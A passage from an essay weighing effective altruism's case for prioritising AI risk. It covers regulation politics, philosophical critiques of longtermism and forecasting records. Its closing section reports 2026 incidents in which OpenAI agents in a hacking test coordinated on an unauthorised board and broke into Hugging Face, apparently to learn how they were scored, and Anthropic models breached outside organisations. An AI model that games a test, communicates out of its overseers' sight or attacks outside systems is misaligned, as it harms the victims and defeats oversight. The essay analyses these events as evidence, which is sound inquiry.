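Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP in November that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that its members could explain their reasoning better. He saw the attention as a chance to be more open, because people had become curious. His answer addresses people who misunderstand effective altruism, but some critics, such as those who think governments should put their own citizens first, may understand it well and still disagree.

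Anthropic's leaders say they do not belong to the movement. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Askell, now a philosopher at Anthropic, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said in interviews that he is not a member. These statements may well reflect how they see themselves, but they leave out much of the company's history. Dario Amodei once shared a home with Karnofsky, now his brother-in-law, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic. Scribner cites TIME's finding that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Singer writes that effective altruists inspired the calls for pacing, which goes further than Anthropic would like.

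The movement therefore has real influence, but it did not invent the fear. Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might one day take control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That year he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics could point out that Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, but this does not explain why two scientists with established careers and no need of the money came to fear what their research had made possible.

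Many ordinary people share the concern. Singer cites an Ipsos poll, published in March 2026, in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. The poll came out months before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so the events in the Stanford Review's account cannot have caused this result.

### Who supported which rules

If AI companies wanted regulation to protect themselves, we would expect the largest ones to support it and small competitors to bear most of the cost. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, does not fit this prediction well. It would have required safety plans for new models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford to build. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early version and asked for changes. After the legislature made some of those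 changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own AI company.

A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements. Anthropic also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which several of the largest technology companies wanted.

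Most established companies therefore resisted the rules that were supposed to protect them. The charge is more plausible against Anthropic, which had already published a safety policy, so SB 53 added little to its work and required its rivals to do something similar. A law can also start with the largest companies and extend to smaller ones later. These are good reasons to examine the thresholds in each bill, but both points would also hold for a company that wants the law because it thinks AI is dangerous.

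Opponents of regulation have financial interests of their own. Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups and in SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that some officials privately researched whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. It also reports that Musk, Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it. Musk had already said publicly that he agreed with Amodei.

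Some of Trump's advisers had also become worried. In spring 2026 officials judged that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that it threatened national security. They began to plan government reviews of new models before release, which Trump had ended when he returned to office. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks, and he and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, got Trump to sign a weaker version. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Bessent was worried about banks rather than extinction, and his concern did not come from effective altruism.

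## Whether the far-future argument survives philosophical criticism

Strong longtermists need a view about how long humanity will last, because they multiply a small reduction in risk by the number of people who would live if humanity survived. Scott Bessent could worry about AI attacks on banks without any such view. Some philosophers accept that future people matter as much as present ones but still think the longtermists' calculation is mistaken. Others doubt that anyone should base decisions on it.

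### Thorstad's result

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants the longtermist assumptions that adding happy people to the world is good and that we should maximise expected value. He then asks how valuable it is to make this century safer if later centuries will be dangerous too.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, makes three assumptions. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Nothing valuable happens after extinction. Let V be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − r we survive this century, gain v, and then face a future just like the one we face now, which is also worth V. So:

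V = (1 − r)(v + V)

Solving this gives V = v(1 − r)/r, and surviving the century is worth v + V, or v/r.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the project adds:

fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If r is 20%, surviving this century is worth 5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and 2% of 5v is 0.1v. If r is 2%, surviving is worth 50v, but cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, and 0.2% of 50v is also 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but the expected future is worth correspondingly less. Even a project that eliminated this century's risk entirely would add only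 v.

In this model, a proportional cut in risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, and a cut of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% adds 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% adds 0.5v. Many people assume instead that a high risk makes prevention more valuable.

If a century contains 10 billion lives, 0.1v is still worth a billion lives. That is a lot, but Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which made it 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets if there will be 10¹⁴ future people. But if every century carries a 20% risk, surviving this one is worth only five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The money then saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each,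 which is only twice as cost-effective as bednets.

Thorstad tries several changes that might support the larger figure, but none produces an astronomical value. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. A project that reduced the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about 0.56v.

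### The time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilisation that learns how to destroy itself enters a "time of perils", which it survives only if it learns to control its new powers. Suppose this period lasts N centuries, counting the present one, and that the risk then falls permanently to a low level s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

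fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the second part is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v, which is 160 times the original 0.1v.

The table gives the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies the same formula to a lower risk.

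| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |
| 0.0001% | 16,000v | 8,200v | 2,700v | 290v | 0.5v |

So the danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares our situation to that of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the days she has left.

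He doubts that the danger will end soon. Longtermists think the risk is high because technology has become more destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall anyway.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example more patient and more united. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. A country with 5% of the world's population already bears 5% of the loss from extinction, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to act as that country does. He thinks the risk has to fall by far more than a factor of twenty.

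Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that Thorstad considers one of the best. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technologies. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could direct one towards it. And each country would rather let others pay for safety.

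Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably millennia away.

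Thorstad leaves out the reason that matters most for AI, that a sufficiently powerful system might end the danger itself. He says in a footnote that the question is too large for the paper. Richard Chappell, in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), suggests that a friendly AI with almost godlike powers could prevent people from doing grave harm. MacAskill cites a paper claiming that an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that this assumes something close to world peace.

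Surviving the development of AI might reduce the risk even without such a guardian, since Ord attributes more than half of this century's risk to AI. But the other risks would remain, and they are much higher than one in a million.

Longtermists don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-permanent safety is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Together these give a 1% chance of lasting safety, which divides the value of preventing extinction by 100. In Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious comparison, AI safety would still beat bednets by 40 to 1. To reverse that result on this ground alone, a critic would have to put the chance of lasting safety below about 1 in 4,000.

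That seems too confident, given how little anyone knows about the next few centuries. Thorstad has nevertheless shown that longtermists need an extra premise, which a reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post spelled out. The premise is that one dangerous technology, used well, could remove the danger from all the others. People who don't believe in superintelligence will reject that premise.

### Estimates of risk and population

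Thorstad finds related problems in published estimates. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) begins with Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom imagines people living on Earth for another ten million centuries, but humanity could die out in any of those centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need to keep the risk down to about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century, and most of the reduction would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

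A second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. In their most favourable case, this buys a year of future life for about 13 cents. But people who escape a pandemic may die in some other catastrophe. If the total risk is 20% per century, the price rises to $50, and if the money reduces biological risk only in this century, it rises to $250. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can buy a year of life for about $100.

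Longtermists may also have overestimated how many people there will be. They often multiply the number the Earth or the galaxy could support by the time humanity might last. But women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and most rich countries have long been below the level that keeps a population stable. In *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if this continues, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 25 billion future people, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save 250,000 of them at $4,000 each, the same cost per life as bednets.

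Fertility could recover, for instance if groups that have many children become a larger share of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children don't always share their parents' wish for a large family. He leaves out digital minds, which could multiply quite differently and account for much of the population in the largest estimates.

Even if people settle space, the far-future argument depends on how fast they spread. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared global health with reducing extinction risk, assuming that people eventually settle space at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk was the better choice if later extinction risk was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad adds the assumption that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

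Bentham's Bulldog gives much the same reply as before. If there is a 1% chance that people will fill space with happy minds, the expected population falls only a hundredfold, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10⁵². The reduction matters much more if the starting figure is 10¹⁴.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by month 17.9 and approaches infinity at month 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect slower growth:

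- **Ideas become harder to find.** In 2014 it took 18 times as much research effort to double the number of transistors on a chip as it had in 1971.
- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If a tenth of a process cannot go any faster, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.
- **Hardware has physical limits.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors cannot shrink much below their present size.
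- **Better hardware brings smaller gains in ability.** Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement at chess, Go and weather prediction.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can have large results, giving the example that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of a field cannot show that progress will keep accelerating.

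Thorstad's reasons count most against growth that continues for many orders of magnitude. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade requires much less growth. They expect AI research effort to grow about 25-fold each year, which could easily make up for an 18-fold decline in productivity over four decades. A shortage of chips or electricity could still prevent this. Thorstad also wrote before Amodei reported in 2026 that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Amodei's report is evidence that self-improvement has begun, but not that it will continue for long.

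If there is no intelligence explosion, people who predict an AI catastrophe have more to explain. Slower progress gives governments and rival systems time to respond. Less powerful systems might be able to hack computers or manipulate people but not kill everyone. Thorstad notes that even using all the world's nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. If the danger is far off, today's safety research may be irrelevant to the AI that exists by then.

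Slower progress would also make AI less likely to end the time of perils soon, because both the AI that nobody can stop and the guardian Chappell imagines would have to be far more capable than people.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism, in decision theory, means letting tiny probabilities of vast value dominate every choice. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people, so the expected number is 10⁴⁸. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives in expectation. By this reasoning, a donor who could save a million children for certain ought to fund that project instead, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

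Bentham's Bulldog adds that any chance of infinite value outweighs everything finite. Another reader pointed out that buying bednets also has some chance of leading to infinite value, so by this reasoning both options have infinite value and we cannot compare them.

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the more plausible ways for their argument to fail, but fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain. A 99% chance of saving a million seems better, and 99% of that chance for a prize a thousand times larger seems better still. After about 2,750 such steps, you have accepted a one-in-a-trillion chance. To refuse it, you must reject one of the steps, or accept every step and still deny that the last gamble is better than the first. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas develop this argument in detail. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, proves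 similar results against critics who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people.

Longtermists can also reply that the probabilities for AI are not so small. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, and governments routinely spend money on less likely dangers. But a $100 donation has only a 1 in 1 trillion chance. Someone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities therefore has to decide whether to judge each donation separately or the whole effort together.

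### Cluelessness and Schwitzgebel's objections

We are clueless about an action when its long-run effects may outweigh its known effects and we cannot tell whether those long-run effects are good or bad. In a 2016 paper, Greaves separates harmless cases from troubling ones. A child you pull from a pond might have a descendant who becomes a tyrant, but she is equally likely to have one who overthrows a tyrant. These possibilities balance, so you can ignore them. In the troubling cases, we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, research that makes AI easier to control could prevent a takeover, but it could also make AI more useful to a dictator.

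Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks we are clueless about everything in the very distant future. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025), he concludes that effects a billion years from now should not influence our decisions at all. He offers two arguments about such effects that he does not endorse, to show how easy such arguments are to invent.

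In the first case, humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction per century, which gives it a 13.3% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A nuclear war now would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it might frighten the survivors into lowering the risk to 1.9% per century. The chance of lasting 10,000 years would then rise to 14% overall, so we should start the war. In the second case, humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years and ruin the planet for other animals. If we peacefully died out now, dolphins might thrive for a billion years, so we should die out.

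Chappell had answered an earlier version of the nuclear example in 2022. He thought a war was much more likely to set civilisation back permanently than to make it more cautious, and pointed out that governments were not investing seriously in pandemic prevention even after Covid. More generally, he thought we should expect wealth, knowledge and good institutions to help humanity unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, just as we expect education to help a person. Schwitzgebel replied that there is such a reason, because greater knowledge and power have made the 21st century more dangerous than the 17th. Chappell agreed that this could justify slowing some technologies, but saw no reason to think that improving global health does harm in the long run.

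Cluelessness about long-term effects is a problem for bednets as well as AI safety, since saving lives also affects population, politics and economic growth for centuries. It favours bednets over AI safety only if we may disregard the effects we cannot predict. Schwitzgebel suggests doing roughly that, by assuming that distant effects make no difference unless we have good evidence that they do.

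He also argues that if the universe lasts forever, every action may have infinitely many good and bad effects, in which case their total is undefined. If we ignore whatever happens after the last stars burn out, he asks why we shouldn't stop counting sooner. Like the argument from cluelessness, this is a problem for anyone who adds up all of an action's consequences, including someone who buys bednets.

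His other argument is that even an effect that is probably good becomes negligible over a billion years, because the chance that it persists shrinks with every century. Greaves and MacAskill's best answer is that some states, such as extinction, persist indefinitely. That explains how our actions could have lasting effects, but not how we know that humanity's survival would be good for the world in a billion years.

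In the 2022 blog post that Chappell was answering, Schwitzgebel had raised three other objections:

- **Humanity will not last.** A risk of 1% per century leaves less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of surviving a million years. Chappell replied that the risk may fall, and Schwitzgebel conceded that a 1% chance of long survival might be reasonable, though he later wavered.
- **We may care more about people close to us in time.** Chappell asks us to imagine burning all the world's fossil fuels for two centuries of luxury and leaving everyone afterwards with a hard life. He thinks this would clearly be wrong. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says it shows only that we shouldn't discount the future so steeply.
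- **Dreams of the far future may become an excuse to neglect people now.** Chappell says that the people he knows who care most about the far future also seem to do the most for the poor and for farmed animals. This is an impression rather than a measurement.

### If only people now alive count

Someone who rejects strong longtermism may still want to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. Half of the objections do not affect that aim:

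| Objection | Effect on the far-future case | Effect on the case from people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Later centuries may be just as dangerous | Large, unless there is a fair chance of lasting safety | None |
| Few people may be born in future | Large if the estimate starts at 10¹⁴, small if it starts at 10⁵² | None |
| Fanaticism | Serious when the argument relies on tiny chances of vast populations | Smaller, because at most 8 billion lives are at stake |
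| Cluelessness about the distant future | Serious | None, if only effects on living people count |
| Uncertainty about whether safety work helps | Serious | Serious |
| Doubts about an intelligence explosion | Serious | Serious, because they make a catastrophe in our lifetimes less likely |

Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some work on existential risk, and says his models do little to challenge that case. Schwitzgebel accepts much of Ord's practical advice and wants people to plan for the next few centuries.

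In Thorstad's simplest model, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%. But if only people now alive count, the cut is worth ten times as much at the higher risk, because it saves 160 million lives in expectation rather than 16 million.

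## Whether forecasts and early preparation have been borne out

Someone who considers only people alive today needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Effective altruists made AI a priority in 2016 based on forecasts that covered several decades. Those decades haven't passed, so nobody can say yet whether the forecasts were right. But some shorter forecasts can now be checked, and ten years of AI progress give some idea of whether the longer ones were reasonable.

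### Estimates from 2016 and 2020

Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 could have been sound even if none arrives by then, since it allowed for up to a 90% chance of that. We can instead check whether well-informed people now find 10% too high. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts gave on average a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, compared with 31.5% for the superforecasters. The panel's question covers four more years than Karnofsky's, and its answers are still only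 forecasts, but if they are roughly right, Karnofsky's minimum was cautious.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy was more systematic. She estimated how much computation a human brain does, used that to estimate the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system, and projected when someone could afford it. Her median was 2052, the figure Scott Alexander cited. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough.

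The research group Epoch built a similar model that used scaling laws, the measured relationship between an AI model's computing power and its performance, instead of a comparison with brains. With Epoch's default inputs, the median year is 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* cautions that these inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. Two reasonable estimates of the same requirement, one using newer data, therefore gave dates about 16 years apart. Such models can show what a forecast depends on, but a donor cannot use them to work out how much time she has.

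### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. It wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds, and it offered money for persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, "extinction" meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so the term covered outcomes in which a few people survived on remote islands.

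The overall medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts in the last row are the AI specialists.

| Median chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of AI risk is about eight times the superforecasters'. If $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, it would save 2.4 million living people in expectation on the experts' estimate, at about $420 each, and about 300,000 on the superforecasters', at $3,300 each. The higher figure is only slightly less than the cost of saving a life with bednets, and that advantage would disappear if the catastrophe came late in the century. Both groups nevertheless favoured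 AI as a use for extra resources.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't soon be tested. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants gave more ordinary explanations, such as hastily written notes and waits of over a week for a reply.

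About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. Their median is therefore weak evidence that specialists outside the movement share its fears. The wording of the question may matter too. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities.

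By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on competition maths problems (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
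| Its score on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But both had expected green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide to advance much faster than they did, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

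Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. These results don't show that the experts are also nearer the truth about extinction, since someone can correctly predict that AI will pass a maths test and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If faster progress has led some of them to think arrival by then more likely, they should, by their own reasoning, raise their estimates. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

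### The range of forecasts in late 2026

The institute's 2026 panel also forecast whether and when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

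The panel may again have underestimated the pace of progress. METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human. The panel's experts expected the best model to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had solved 94%. He found that only the leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. As a founder of 80,000 Hours, he has a reason to like this result, though he reports his misses in detail. He also notes that most forecasters correctly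 expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

The AI Futures Project makes some of the fastest forecasts. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Some of the scenario's details had proved wrong, such as China merging its AI projects by mid-2026. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

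METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI that can replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4%.

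This was a large change to base on one report. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and the forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks people need plans for both possibilities. He also reports Paul Christiano's warning that, at the current pace, AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

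The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for their models on real tasks inside the companies. He calculates that the models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the work may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending may explain much of the recent acceleration.

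Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a broader alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of changing organisations to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with people remaining in control.

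Rapid progress in mathematics does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and the lack of large economic effects so far fits it. AI research is the hardest case for their view because the usual obstacles to adoption are weaker there. A company that builds a model can use it the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators. If METR's estimate holds up, AI could improve quickly inside a few companies while most other workplaces change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about hospitals and law firms, but their view would be much less reassuring about AI that escapes its developer's control.

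### Garfinkel's doubts

Well before the recent attacks on the movement, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told an effective altruism conference that the published arguments for prioritising AI were not decisive (Garfinkel 2018, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*). He agreed that AI would probably change the world enormously, but said it did not follow that early work on it would be valuable. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the Industrial Revolution could have done very little to make it turn out better today. For a longtermist, early work is worthwhile only if the outcome is still undecided, people can influence it, and the result will last.

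Nobody has shown that any decision made about AI so far will still matter in a century. Companies have signed safety commitments and states have passed laws, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause within a few years of making it. Garfinkel found few examples of choices with predictable effects that lasted even hundreds of years, and did not expect irreversible decisions about AI soon. Doubt about lasting effects matters less to someone who only wants to prevent a disaster in the next decade.

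Garfinkel was also unconvinced by the best-known accident scenario. In it, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and pursues it in a way nobody intended. He pointed out that developers usually train a system towards a goal as it becomes more capable, and that machines already learned things nobody could define precisely, such as how to recognise a face.

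Events have supported much of this criticism. Several companies have advanced at a similar pace. Today's language models interpret vague instructions well, so it now seems unlikely that a system would destroy the world because it misunderstood the word "paperclip". But a system can understand what people want and still do something else. Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden jump also look weaker if AI has begun to speed up its own development, though no such jump has happened.

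Garfinkel's complaint about a lack of scrutiny is now mostly out of date. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply from someone who shared the movement's concern, agreed that the case had no good critics, because sceptical researchers did not think criticising it was worth their time. Since then Thorstad has examined the arguments in detail, and Narayanan and Kapoor have developed a rival account.

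Garfinkel also warned about "justification drift", in which people keep the same priority but change their reasons for it. He had noticed it in himself, as his main fear had shifted from accidents towards war between great powers. Effective altruists have since added concentrated power, digital minds and AI character to their reasons, though this may be because they have learned more. They can test for drift by asking which findings would make them spend less on AI, and whether they would have given the same answer five years ago.

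Garfinkel still considered AI possibly the most promising cause, mainly because so few people worked on it, though he thought no cause was certain to improve the distant future. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he supported expanding the field but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers they had attracted.

### The 2026 incidents

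The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's August report, they exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and hundreds of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents probably attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that its agents were likely responsible, a conclusion it reached several days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations, during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly.

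The July attack resembles Karnofsky's 2016 example of a system that tampers with the sensor recording its reward. In both cases, a system given a task focuses instead on how people measure success. Karnofsky had feared that tests would miss such behaviour. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, when developers would hope to find a problem, but the test was connected closely enough to the outside world for them to cause real damage.

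Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. The agents did harm while they were still being tested, which is a problem for their view. But they also want defences outside the model, such as ordinary computer security, and Hugging Face did notice the intruder.

The incidents support concerns about oversight because OpenAI chose the test, ran the agents and had strong reason to watch them, yet learned what they had done only after the victim reported it. Supervision will be harder for a company that runs far more agents on less closely studied work.

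These events are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into a computer system was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, and nothing in the attack showed that they could have kept running despite attempts to stop them.

It also does little to settle the disagreement in the persuasion tournament. Participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators, so people with very different estimates of extinction risk may expect much the same events in the near future. An incident is evidence for one side only if that side thought it much more likely than the other did. It would be more informative if agents repeatedly copied themselves to other computers to avoid a shutdown, or if companies ran millions of capable agents for several years and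 caught every serious attempt to escape.

### What early money helped to build

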